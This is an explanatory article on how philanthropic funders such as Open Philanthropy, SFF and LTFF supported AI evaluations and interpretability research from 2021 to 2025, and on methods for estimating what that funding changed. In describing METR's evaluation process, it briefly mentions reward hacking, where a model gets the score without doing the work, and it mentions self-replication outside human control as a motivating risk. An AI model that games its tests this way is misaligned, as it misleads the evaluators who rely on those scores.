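# Philanthropic funding and the growth of AI evaluations and interpretability research, 2021 to 2025

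## What are AI evaluations and interpretability research, and who funded them in 2021?

AI evaluations and interpretability research are two branches of AI safety, the field concerned with preventing harm from advanced AI systems. Evaluators give a model tasks and measure how well it does them. Tests for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping with a cyberattack or acting autonomously for long periods, are called dangerous-capability evaluations. Interpretability researchers look inside the model. Modern AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from billions of numbers. An automatic training process adjusts these numbers, and nobody writes down what they mean. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by its internal parts and computations.

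In early 2021, perhaps a few dozen people worked on AI evaluations or interpretability. By 2025 both subfields had their own organisations and training programmes, and a handful of philanthropic funders had funded each. It is much harder to establish that this funding caused the growth than that the subfields received it.

### Testing what a model can do

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, gives AI models a task that takes a skilled programmer about eight hours. The model receives a Python program that simulates trades and must make it about 30 times faster by writing custom code for a graphics chip, without breaking anything the program already does. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) includes this task among its examples.

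A language model on its own only produces text, so evaluators wrap it in a scaffold, which is software that lets the model run commands, edit files, look at the results and choose its next step. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first tune the scaffold on a small set of practice tasks. They then run every test task six times independently, limiting the time and the amount of text the model may produce in each run. A program scores the outcome, and people check suspicious runs for reward hacking, where the model gets the score without doing the work. The process takes at least a week or two per model, mostly because things break.

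One task tells you little, so Kwa and colleagues put 170 of them on a common scale. They had skilled professionals attempt most of the tasks and timed them, over more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours. For each model they then fitted a curve:

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. The model therefore succeeds half the time when *t* = *h*, and *h* is its "50% time horizon". The horizon rose from two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025. It doubled about every seven months over that period, and Kwa and colleagues thought the trend might have sped up since 2024. Models have since been becoming too capable for the tasks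 to measure. In May 2026 METR warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. That November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

The number measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model can run unattended. The tasks are cleaner than most real work, with a clear goal and an automatic score. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on messier tasks.

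The argument for testing a model on a harmless task, such as making a trading simulator faster, is that a model that can finish long technical projects unaided is closer to finishing harmful ones. Kwa and colleagues name weapons development and self-replication outside human control as examples. Other evaluations test a harmful skill directly. Both kinds matter in practice because many AI companies have promised to decide on their safeguards by measuring specific capabilities.

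### Looking inside the network

A model asked to complete the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" will answer "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised the whole answer. An evaluation would mark it correct either way. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which of these Claude 3.5 Haiku does. Haiku is a small commercial model from their employer, the AI company Anthropic.

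Reading the network's neurons directly explains little, because a typical neuron takes part in many unrelated jobs. The researchers instead trained a substitute for part of the network, made of 30 million "features" of which only a few are active at a time. The substitute is related to the sparse autoencoder, a tool that many interpretability researchers adopted in 2023 and 2024. The team labelled features by looking at the texts that activate them, then traced how features influenced one another on the way to the answer and drew the result as a graph. In the Dallas case, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin".

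A graph like that is only a hypothesis about the original model, since it describes the substitute, so the researchers tested it by interfering with the original. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that prompt it to name a capital, it gave words that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, which they had found using a similar sentence about Oakland, it answered "Sacramento". So the intermediate step was real, though Lindsey and colleagues also found a memorised shortcut working alongside it.

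The researchers report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are the successes. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) adds that a person needs a few hours to understand one of the graphs this method produces, even for a prompt of a few dozen words.

Such work did not require a company's own model. In an older study, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) examined GPT-2 small, which anyone can download. They studied how it completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom left the shop, Tom gave the keys to", where the right ending is "Anna". They traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, the components that move information between words, and grouped them into seven classes by function. Their checks supported the explanation but also revealed gaps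 in it. The team worked at the University of California, Berkeley, and at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that relied on grants.

### The two subfields in early 2021

Neither the METR suite nor the Dallas study could have existed in early 2021, when the most capable public language model was GPT-3. An evaluator would have learned almost nothing about GPT-3 from long tasks. To measure models from before 2023, Kwa and colleagues had to write a special set of tasks that take a person between one and thirty seconds.

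AI testing in 2021 consisted of benchmarks and companies' own checks before releasing a model. University researchers and company staff published the benchmarks, which were sets of questions with known answers, mostly to track progress in language understanding or reasoning. OpenAI had held back the full GPT-2 for much of 2019 over worries about misuse and invited a few outside research groups to study the problem, but it arranged this itself and for only one model. No independent organisation tested frontier models (the most capable of their day) for dangerous capabilities. METR and Apollo Research, the best-known nonprofits that now do so, took their present form in 2023.

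Interpretability research was further along. Chris Olah's team at OpenAI published detailed accounts of small circuits inside image-recognition networks in 2020, and Olah was among the staff who left to start Anthropic in 2021. University researchers also worked on interpretability, mostly on vision models. Nonprofits did hardly any interpretability research, and Redwood Research was only founded that year.

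### The funders

Open Philanthropy was the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It also supports other causes, including global health and farm animal welfare. In November 2025 it changed its name to Coefficient Giving. It reports giving more than $4 billion across all causes since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

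Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which has made grants since 2019, usually in two rounds a year. *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open*, a notice for the late 2021 round, announced an estimated $8–12 million from Tallinn and another donor, Jed McCaleb, and directed applicants to a statement of Tallinn's priorities.

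The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) works on a smaller scale and often pays individuals. *July 2021*, the fund's mid-2021 payout report by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, lists $982,469 for 18 grantees, or about $55,000 each, though not all of it was for AI. Adam Gleave and Evan Hubinger, two of the five people who wrote the report, were AI safety researchers.

The FTX Future Fund opened later, in February 2022, with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. It closed that November, when FTX went bankrupt.

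Typical grant sizes reflect this difference in scale. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of grant databases with data up to 2024, gives the median AI safety grant as $257,000 for Open Philanthropy, $100,000 for SFF and $25,000 for LTFF. But some of LTFF's money came from the other two. LTFF had just received $675,000 from Tallinn through SFF when Bergal and colleagues wrote their report, and the *Overview* puts Open Philanthropy's share of LTFF's money in 2022 at about 40%. Counting the funders behind a project can therefore count the same money twice.

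### How a funder can steer research

In 2021, Open Philanthropy issued a request for proposals (RFP) for research on large neural networks, including interpretability and measuring risks. In an RFP, a funder describes the research it wants and invites applications. RFPs mostly influence people who already have jobs and laboratories. They make funding available for a topic and show doctoral students and young professors that someone takes it seriously, which may matter even to those who never apply. Their weakness is that applicants can use the funder's vocabulary to describe work they already planned to do.

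With a targeted grant, the funder chooses both the recipient and the project. In November 2023, for example, Open Philanthropy gave EleutherAI, a group known for training open language models, $2.6 million for interpretability research. Such a grant can get an existing team to take up a subject, or let a team already working on it continue for longer and hire. General support, which is not tied to a project, gives the funder much less influence over the research because the organisation's leaders set the agenda.

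Founding grants pay for the first staff, office and computing of an organisation that is new or does not yet exist. SFF's $882,000 for Apollo Research in 2023, the year it started, is an example. A funder can in principle make the most difference with these grants, because an organisation goes on hiring, training people and choosing questions long after the first payment, and because an AI company can sign an access agreement with an institution more easily than with a few freelancers. It is also hardest to guess what would have happened without these grants, because founders who are good enough to win one may well have won another.

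Fellowships pay people rather than projects. A programme such as MATS, which Open Philanthropy supported, places newcomers with an experienced mentor for some months, and the choice of mentors largely determines what the newcomers study. Companies also run fellowships. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) reports that participants in the company's fellows programme led the work on the public version of the software behind the Dallas study. A fellowship adds to a field only if its fellows would otherwise have done something else, and programmes that select hard for talent and commitment tend to pick people who would have entered the field anyway.

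### Two explanations for the growth

One explanation is that philanthropic funding caused the two subfields to grow. Independent evaluators have few potential customers apart from the companies they are supposed to check, and METR, for example, accepts no money from AI companies, though it uses free access to their models. Professors work on subjects they can get grants for, and newcomers cannot spend half a year learning a new subject without an income. If this explanation is right, then without Open Philanthropy and the other funders, the two subfields would have been smaller in 2025 or developed later, or the same people would have worked on something else.

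The rival explanation is researcher momentum, meaning that both fields would have grown anyway because of researchers' interests, earlier results, company hiring or public attention. Models improved until it was both possible and urgent to test them on long tasks. Interpretability researchers could build on the early circuits work. Companies with billions in investment hired for both subjects, and governments took an interest too after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Funders read the same papers and knew the same people as the researchers. On this account, they paid for work that was already on its way, and replacement funding (money another source provides when the first doesn't) would have filled much of the gap if the funders had stayed out.

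The same fact can often be read either as a funder setting an agenda or as researchers with an agenda finding a funder. The 2021 RFP is an example. Its section on risks came from Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor rather than a grants officer, who later co-authored the GPT-2 study by Wang and colleagues. *Measuring and forecasting risks* argued that measuring such risks systematically would spur progress on them and let people hold models to safety standards. Beth Barnes, who gave input on the text, went on to found METR.

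The effect of the interpretability grants is also unclear. Open Philanthropy lists five recipients, all at universities, including David Bau at Northeastern and Ruth Fong at Princeton. Bau and Fong had both been publishing on the inner workings of vision networks since 2017. The grants may have let them do more research, do it sooner, or turn to language models, but they may also have paid for papers that both would have written anyway.

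## How can the effect of funding be separated from researchers' own momentum?

The effect of a grant is what happened minus what would have happened without it:

$$\text{effect} = Y_1 - Y_0$$

If the outcome is the number of interpretability papers in 2024, *Y*₁ is the number that researchers published and *Y*₀, the counterfactual, is the number they would have published without philanthropic funding. People who study the effects of funding can count *Y*₁ but have to estimate *Y*₀, because 2024 happened only once, with the funding. They can base the estimate on evidence such as earlier years, similar researchers who got no money, or records of what a grantee had planned.

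### Four effects of a grant

The effect of a grant depends on what would have happened without it. For example, a researcher named Ana might win a grant in 2022 and publish an interpretability paper in 2023. If she would otherwise have taken a software job, and nobody else would have written the paper, the grant created new work. If she would have found money elsewhere and written the same paper in 2025, the grant accelerated it by two years. If she would have spent the time on computer vision, the grant redirected research from that field to interpretability. If she would have written the same paper in the same year on a university salary, the funder only selected someone who was already going to do the work, and the grant had no effect, even if Ana thanks the funder in the paper and the funder lists it among its results.

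In a fast-growing field, funding that only makes research happen sooner can look like funding that produces additional research. If output doubles every year, bringing everything forward by *d* years multiplies the output of any given year by 2^*d*, so a head start of three months adds 19% and one of six months adds 41%. The two effects can be told apart only once growth levels off, because a field that was only accelerated ends up the same size as it would have without the funding. Acceleration can still be worth funding, since a safety test is less useful if it arrives after companies have released the models it was meant for.

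The value of redirecting researchers depends on the work they gave up. A doctoral student who moves from computer vision to interpretability adds a person to AI safety, but one who moves from another branch of AI safety raises the number of interpretability researchers without changing the total in AI safety.

A grant to an organisation usually has several of these effects at once. Founders who were determined to start anyway may use the money to start a year earlier, then hire some people away from companies and keep others who would have left research.

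### An invented example

Suppose that researchers in a small field publish 40 papers in one year and 80 in the next. A grant programme then starts, and in the third year they publish 180. (All the numbers are invented.)

Output had just doubled to 80 papers when the money arrived, and it then rose by 100 to 180. If output had doubled again without the programme, researchers would have published 160 papers anyway, so the funder could claim credit for at most 20. Crediting the funder with all 100 assumes that the field would have stopped growing just as the money arrived.

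The answer depends heavily on the assumed trend:

| Assumed growth without the programme | Papers expected in year three | Papers left for the funder to explain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 100 |
| 40 more papers each year | 120 | 60 |
| Doubling each year | 160 | 20 |
| Faster than before (2.5 times), say after a famous result | 200 | −20 |

An increase from 40 papers in the first year to 80 in the second fits both adding 40 papers a year and doubling every year. The funder gets three times as much credit if the first trend is assumed to have continued without funding than if the second is, and two data points can't show which assumption is right. A longer history would help, but both AI safety subfields were so small before 2021 that a few prolific researchers could change the growth rate.

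Even the 20 extra papers may not be due to the grants. A company might have released a striking new model in the same year and drawn in researchers who never saw the grant programme. Difference-in-differences can help account for this by comparing the change in the funded field with the change in a similar field that got no money. Dates also help, since a grant cannot have caused a paper that was finished before its authors applied. The grants may also have only sped up work that would have happened anyway. In a field that doubles yearly, publishing 180 papers instead of 160 means being about two months ahead.

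Extrapolating the earlier trend can also hide a real effect of funding. If the same funder had been making small grants for years, those grants may have caused some of the earlier doubling. The extrapolation would then attribute growth that the funder had paid for to researchers' own momentum. This is plausible because Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety well before 2021.

### Comparing narrow winners with narrow losers

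Applicants who narrowly missed the same funding are a better stand-in for the counterfactual. Economists call comparing them with those who narrowly won it a regression discontinuity design. Reviewers score every application, and the funder pays for the best ones until the budget runs out. Applicants far above the cutoff probably differ from those far below it in talent, experience and reputation, so comparing all winners with all losers would confuse the effect of the money with the reviewers' skill at picking strong applicants. But scores are imprecise, so whether an applicant near the cutoff gets funded depends mostly on luck, such as one generous reviewer or a slightly larger budget that year.

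The analyst therefore takes the applicants just on either side of the cutoff, checks that their records were similar before the decision, and follows both groups for some years. The estimated effect is any jump in outcomes at the cutoff:

$$\tau = \lim_{s \downarrow c} E[Y \mid S = s] \;-\; \lim_{s \uparrow c} E[Y \mid S = s]$$

Here *S* is the review score (higher is better), *c* is the cutoff, and *Y* is the later outcome. The formula is the average outcome of people who barely won minus the average outcome of those who barely lost.

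Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, applied this to applications made to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) from 1980 to 2000. A grant worth roughly $1.7 million led to only about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of around 7%. Jacob and Lefgren's explanation is that scientists who are turned down for an NIH grant find other funding and carry on. Their estimate therefore compares scientists winning the grant with relying on their next best source of funding, which is also the relevant comparison for Open Philanthropy's grants. In early 2021, though, a would-be independent evaluator of AI models had far fewer alternative funders than an American biologist, so the effect of a grant could have been larger.

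The effect of funding is unusually easy to isolate at the Dutch research council, because it awards its early-career grants strictly by score. These grants were worth €250,000 and went to people who had recently finished a doctorate. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, compared the two applicants just above each cutoff with the two just below. Among the narrow winners, 26% went on to win the council's mid-career grant, compared with 10% of the narrow losers. The winners also collected about €180,000 more in later grants over eight years, excluding the original grant. Their chance of being a full professor 10 to 16 years later was 28%, against 19% for the losers. Applicants at neighbouring ranks away from the cutoff did not differ in this way, which makes it hard to attribute the gap to ability.

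However, Bol and colleagues found no jump at the cutoff in publications, citations or the h-index, which combines the two. Part of the funding gap arose because losing discouraged people from applying again. Only 40% of narrow losers later applied for the mid-career grant, compared with 59% of narrow winners. Dividing wins by applications gives a success rate of about 44% for the winners and 25% for the losers. If the losers had applied as often as the winners but kept their lower success rate, about 15% of them would have won. On that rough calculation, discouragement explains about a third of the gap. The rest comes from the winners' higher success rate when they applied, perhaps because the first grant impressed reviewers.

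The grants a researcher later wins are a poor measure of an earlier funder's effect on research. An early AI safety grant could make someone well known and bring them more grants and job offers without leading anyone to do more research.

A more recent study found a similar result. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, studied 814 people who reached the last stage of early-career competitions at the UK's Medical Research Council between 2006 and 2016. About half of them won. The study weighted the applicants so that winners and losers matched on average in age, earlier income, publications and other recorded characteristics, rather than comparing only those near a cutoff. The winners had more research income afterwards, but the two groups did not differ significantly in publications or citations overall. Women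 who won received more citations than women who lost, but the study tested several outcomes for each sex, so a few positive results are weak evidence. The weighting also can't correct for differences missing from the records, such as the quality of the proposal.

In that study, Stavropoulou and Viney excluded 45 unsuccessful applicants, about a tenth of those rejected at the last stage, because they had won an early-career award from another funder. This choice matters for AI safety. Excluding them makes sense when comparing the effect of a grant with that of no grant. But an analyst who wants to know what one particular funder changed would have to include them, because their other awards replaced the funding they didn't get.

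Rejection can also affect applicants' later work. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) followed scientists who narrowly missed or narrowly won NIH grants early in their careers. The near misses received an average of $0.29 million less NIH money each over the next five years, but the gap disappeared in the five years after that. In the long run, their work outperformed that of the narrow winners. Some of the near misses left the NIH system for good, which removes weaker researchers from the comparison, but that did not seem to account for the whole advantage. A near-miss comparison therefore measures the effect of winning a grant relative to being rejected, not relative to having no funder to apply to, since a rejection may itself discourage people or spur them on.

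All of these studies follow individuals, but a funder that wants to build a field cares about the total across the field. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) used near misses to study whole research areas. They grouped NIH grants by disease, branch of science and year, so that cancer research on cell signalling in a given year was one unit. Within each unit, they looked at the applications close to the cutoff. If luck decides which of these succeed, about half should. Suppose ten applications of equal size are close to the cutoff and seven succeed. The area has then received two extra grants for reasons unrelated to its scientific promise. Comparing lucky areas with unlucky ones shows the effect of additional money.

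Azoulay and colleagues found that an extra $10 million in NIH funding for an area led to 2.7 more patents by private companies, or about one patent for every two or three grants. Half of the patents concerned a different disease from the one the grant was for. They counted all the related patents that companies took out, including those that did not build on NIH work, so the figure is net of any private research that public money crowded out. This is better evidence that grants can make an area grow than any of the studies of individuals provides. It is also compatible with the small effect that Jacob and Lefgren found, because a scientist who misses out on a grant may go on publishing with someone else's money but on another subject. The area then loses research even if the scientist publishes as much as before.

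Any of this would be hard to repeat for AI safety. Azoulay and colleagues had three decades of patents and an agency with a mechanical rule for awarding money, whereas Open Philanthropy made a small number of grants, many of them after talking to people it already knew. A near-miss comparison also covers only applicants near the cutoff. It might show whether a fellowship should have taken 70 people instead of 60, but it reveals little about the few outstanding fellows who may be the reason the programme exists. And when a funder pays to found an organisation such as METR, there is no similar applicant that narrowly missed out to compare it with.

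### How much money it takes to change a topic

A request for proposals can redirect research only if scientists are willing to change topics. Myers (2020) measured this willingness in *The Elasticity of Science*. The NIH normally lets scientists propose what they like, but it sometimes sets money aside for a topic it has chosen. NIH staff told Myers they use these targeted calls to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, so the topics tend to be ones scientists had neglected.

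For each call, Myers considered everyone who might have applied, about 20.2 million pairs of a scientist and a call in total. Software scored how similar the text of each call was to the scientist's earlier publications. On average, the chance that a scientist applied to a given call was about 1 in 1,800. Myers then estimated how this chance changed with similarity and with the amount of money on offer, accounting for the additional competitors that a generous call attracts.

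The amount of money offered and the topic's similarity to scientists' past work both mattered, but similarity mattered far more. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of the article, puts the effect of being in the top 1% for similarity at roughly 100 times that of being at the 80th percentile. A funder would have to offer about four times as much money to get scientists to move one standard deviation further from their past work. An earlier draft put the cost at an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018).

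One standard deviation is a small enough move that most outsiders would consider it the same kind of work. Myers gives the example of virologists who have just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A very similar next project would be to test a dengue vaccine in monkeys. A project one standard deviation further away would be to test a DNA vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, also in monkeys.

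If AI researchers behave like this, the people who answer a call will mostly be those who already work on something close to it, and the funder will mostly select researchers rather than redirect them. But AI researchers can probably change topics more easily. Myers notes that single pieces of biomedical equipment often cost more than $100,000, whereas much early interpretability work needed only a small public model and some rented computing. Doctoral students also have less specialised knowledge to abandon than established professors. Still, habits and reputation discourage people in any field from changing topics, and computing gets expensive for work on the largest models.

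Myers also estimated how productive the grants were and concluded that more productive scientists pursue the targeted ones, which may more than offset the extra cost of redirecting research. This helps a funder who wants results on a topic, but it makes the funder's effect harder to measure, because productive scientists would have published plenty on some topic anyway.

### Tracing one case: did the Rockefeller Foundation create molecular biology?

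A field begins only once, so nobody can compare narrow winners with narrow losers there. Historians and political scientists use process tracing instead. They spell out the steps by which a funder would have caused the result, work out what records each step should have left, and go and look for them. Each piece of evidence *E* shifts the odds according to how much likelier it is if the funder mattered than if it did not:

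$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{funder mattered})}{P(E \mid \text{funder did not matter})}$$

An acknowledgment in a paper is weak evidence that funding changed the research, because grantees thank their funders whether or not it did. A letter in which a chemist agrees to switch from minerals to proteins because the foundation pays only for biology is much stronger evidence. If the money arrived after the scientist had finished the work, it did not change that work.

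The closest historical precedent for a funder trying to build a scientific field is Warren Weaver's programme at the Rockefeller Foundation. Weaver, a mathematician, directed the foundation's natural sciences division from 1932 and wanted to bring the methods of physics and chemistry into biology. The programme paid for work with isotopes, ultracentrifuges, X-ray crystallography and other techniques. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Weaver first called the programme "vital essences", later "experimental biology", and in 1938 coined the term "molecular biology".

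Donors like this story, and Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation establishes molecular biology* credits the foundation with establishing the new science "almost singlehandedly". The historian Robert Kohler's *The Management of Science* (1976) is more careful, but it too presents Weaver as an active manager who had a direction in mind and sought out scientists to pursue it, rather than waiting for good proposals.

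Pnina Abir-Am attacked this view in *The Discourse of Physical Power and Biological Knowledge in the 1930s* (1982). She accepted that the foundation had sped up the move towards studying life at the molecular level, mainly by transferring techniques from the physical sciences, but argued that it did not directly help to build molecular biology as a distinct discipline. In the terms used above, she credited the programme with accelerating and redirecting research, but not with creating the field.

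In 1984, the same journal published four replies, by John Fuerst, Ditta Bartels, Robert Olby and Edward Yoxen, and a response from Abir-Am. Yoxen doubted that transferring technology had been as central to the programme as Abir-Am claimed. Fuerst addressed the definition of molecular biology, which affects how much credit the foundation can claim. If the term means using physical instruments to study large biological molecules, Weaver's grantees were doing it in the 1930s with his funding. If it means explaining how genes store and pass on information, most of the work came later, and the foundation's claim is much weaker.

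Olby's reply concerned two of Weaver's best-known grantees, William Astbury and Linus Pauling. Astbury, a physicist at the University of Leeds, was already taking X-ray pictures of wool fibres before Weaver's programme began. Rockefeller money could help him do more work, faster, but it could not have given him the idea. Pauling, a chemist in California, was known for working out the structures of minerals and other simple crystals. He turned to haemoglobin and other proteins in the mid-1930s, when Weaver was offering money for biology. His case is much better evidence that funding redirected research, though even he might have become interested in proteins without it. The same programme therefore had different effects on different people, which a single verdict on whether it "created" the field would hide.

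A field's name can also exaggerate its funder's influence. Weaver chose the label "molecular biology" to describe work the foundation was already funding. Later counts of the field's founders are likely to include many Rockefeller grantees, partly because of where he drew the boundary. The same could happen in AI safety when funders' calls define which papers belong to a subfield. Archives also make the funder look more important than it was, because a large foundation keeps its correspondence, while scientists who did similar work without its help may leave few records.

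### Open Philanthropy's own study of field-building

Before making most of its AI grants, Open Philanthropy studied how several fields and movements had begun, choosing them partly for their similarity to research on the risks of advanced AI. The resulting report, *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017), concluded mainly that people had already tried most of the obvious ways to build a young academic field, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships, research centres and requests for proposals, and that these often work. Open Philanthropy went on to use several of them in AI safety. This shows that it meant to build fields, but not whether it succeeded.

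Muehlhauser looked most closely at bioethics. In the 1960s, heart transplants and scandals over medical experiments raised ethical questions that American doctors mostly did not want to spend time on. Theologians and philosophers took them up. The Rockefeller Foundation helped fund the Hastings Center, the first major bioethics institute, and the Kennedy Foundation funded the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which had 20 full-time scholars within three years of opening in 1971. Early recruits there wrote two of the most influential documents in the field. Bioethicists were available when government commissions and courts needed experts in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1972, no American medical school that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics; by 1984, 84% required one in medical ethics or bioethics. Muehlhauser estimates that funders achieved this with $10–20 million.

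Muehlhauser's impression was that bioethics would have grown much more slowly without its early philanthropic funders, "but it's hard to know for sure". Other causes clearly contributed. In a survey published in 1983, only 4.3% of the larger American hospitals had an ethics committee. Philanthropists had helped to train the experts, but a presidential commission then encouraged hospitals to set up committees, and by 1985 the share had risen to 60%.

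The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, notes that European doctors faced the same new technologies, but bioethicists gained much less influence there because medical societies had kept control of medical ethics. This counts against the idea that technology alone would have produced the field. It does not show that the money was decisive either, since American grants went into a gap that doctors had left. Separating the effect of the grants from that of the gap would require a country with the gap but no grants.

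Law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal questions, resembles the AI safety cases in other ways. It started at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s, also with help from a foundation. Much of its later growth came from the work of one law professor, Henry Manne, who raised money for seminars, a research centre and fellowships. Of the 33 Olin fellows in Manne's programme, 16 found academic jobs, though there is no way to tell how many would have done so without the fellowship. The subject was already entering the academic mainstream by the time the John M. Olin Foundation began to pay for programmes at elite law schools in the early 1980s. Between 1985 and 1989 Olin and other conservative foundations contributed at least $4.45 million. These large grants followed a field that was already succeeding, and made it permanent by establishing it at one university after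 another.

Philanthropists sustained cryonics (freezing people in the hope of reviving them later) and molecular nanotechnology for decades, but neither field grew much, so long-term funding was not sufficient. Doubts about whether either could ever work may be enough to explain this. Muehlhauser also suspects that advocates hurt their own fields by courting the public before they had done much technical work, and by disparaging the scientists in neighbouring fields whom they most needed to recruit.

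These case studies are weak evidence about how often philanthropy works. Muehlhauser picked cases partly because good sources existed, and people write more histories of fields that succeeded. Muehlhauser studied only bioethics fairly thoroughly and describes the rest as impressions. The case studies are more useful as a guide to what to check in AI safety: whether a scientific idea was ready to exploit, whether some outside event created demand for experts, and whether the money came before or after the field began growing quickly.

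### Which methods the AI safety data allow

| Method | Data it needs | Do they exist for AI safety? |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the earlier trend | Several years of papers or staff numbers from before the funding | Partly; the numbers before 2021 are very small |
| Near-miss comparison | Scores for winners and losers, a clear cutoff, and later careers | Not in public; fellowship programmes hold applicants' scores but have not published such comparisons |
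| Windfalls by research area, as in Azoulay and colleagues | Thousands of scored applications across many areas | No |
| Response to targeted calls, as in Myers | The text of each call, the list of applicants, and the earlier papers of everyone who could have applied | Partly; the calls and many recipients are public, but the full lists of applicants are not |
| Difference-in-differences | A sudden change in funding that hit some groups and spared others | Partly; the collapse of the FTX Future Fund is the best candidate |
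| Process tracing | Dated plans, grant records, letters and interviews | Yes, but patchily, and mostly from funders and grantees themselves |

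## How much money reached each subfield, and did it come before the papers?

Crediting funders with the growth of the two subfields requires knowing how much money each received and how much research it produced every year. Nobody publishes yearly funding figures for each subfield. Funders report totals for AI safety as a whole and disagree on what that includes, so outsiders have to work out the split themselves.

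### Yearly totals by funder

Stephen McAleese compiled the most detailed public count up to 2024, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, mainly from funders' grant databases, and last updated it in January 2025. It covers only work on risks from advanced AI, which leaves out research on fairness or privacy. For 2025 the closest equivalent is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest whose figures are often best guesses from public information. The two sources give these amounts, in millions of dollars:

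| Funder | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | 46 | 63.6 | about 400 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | about 30 | 13.2 | about 35 |
| Longview Philanthropy | – | – | 60 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | – | – | about 30 |
| US National Science Foundation | 10 | 10 | – |
| OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants | – | 9.9 | – |
| Schmidt Sciences | – | – | 10 |
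| Future of Life Institute | – | 5 | – |
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) | 4.3 | 4 | – |
| AI Safety Fund (industry) | – | 3 | – |
| Manifund | – | 1.5 | 6 |

With another $1 million from smaller donors, McAleese's total for 2024 is $111.2 million. That is probably too low, because it doesn't list Longview, which advises large donors and moved $60 million in 2025, a little more than double its 2024 amount. Some rows overlap, however, since Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million of the National Science Foundation's $20 million. For 2022, McAleese estimates that the FTX Future Fund gave $32 million between February and August, though some of it may not have arrived because FTX went bankrupt.

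SFF's 2025 figure covers all its causes. *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* sorts the 89 organisations SFF recommended that year and reports that about $29 million went to AI.

The sixfold jump in the first row is mostly due to a change of definition. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) puts its technical AI safety giving at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. (McAleese's $46 million is for all of AI safety in 2023, so the match is a coincidence.) Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* also counts security and field-building, and gives totals of $168 million and $351 million. The funder's giving grew by a factor of 3.4 on the narrow definition and 2.1 on the broad one. Combining a 2024 figure from one source with a 2025 figure from another can give a misleading growth rate.

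### How much of the 2024 money went to evaluations?

In October 2024, an analyst on the forum LessWrong sorted the technical AI safety grants in Open Philanthropy's database by topic. The analyst found $28 million in grants for 2024, of which 68%, or about $19 million, went to evaluations and benchmarks. Funding for all other technical safety work, including interpretability, had fallen from about $62 million in 2022 to a projected $11 million for all of 2024.

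If those numbers are right, Open Philanthropy was strongly directing research toward testing AI agents. It opened a call for proposals on the subject in late 2023, and within a year most of its technical funding was going to that kind of work.

The analyst classified most grants by title, which is quick but unreliable. A title such as "General support" gives no topic. The largest set of academic awards in 2022 was titled "Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems" and went to researchers working on at least four topics.

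Max Nadeau, who worked on technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy, replied that the figures for 2024 were incomplete. Grants often appear in the database well after the decision to make them. Coefficient Giving's later figure of $46 million is about $18 million higher than the October count, which supports Nadeau if both cover the same kinds of grant.

The share for evaluations could be as low as 41% or as high as 80%, rather than 68%, depending on whether all of that $18 million went to other topics or to evaluations. In the first case, the other topics got $27 million. Even then, their funding fell by more than half from 2022, though the decline may be smaller than it first appeared.

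Starting the comparison in 2022 also makes the decline look steeper. Open Philanthropy often funds several years of work with one grant, such as $11 million over five years for the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2021. Funding therefore appears to fall after a year with many such grants, even if researchers spend the same amount in both years. By 2025 technical giving had more than tripled, so any funding shortage was brief.

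### A test of timing

If funding creates a field, the money should arrive before the papers. In July 2026 an independent compiler published a dataset on LessWrong that allows a rough check of this. It lists 323 dated events in AI safety from 2005 to June 2026, such as foundings, grants and major papers. The compiler assigned each event to one of 18 research directions and attached a source. To measure the amount of research, the compiler counted preprints whose titles or abstracts matched a set of search terms.

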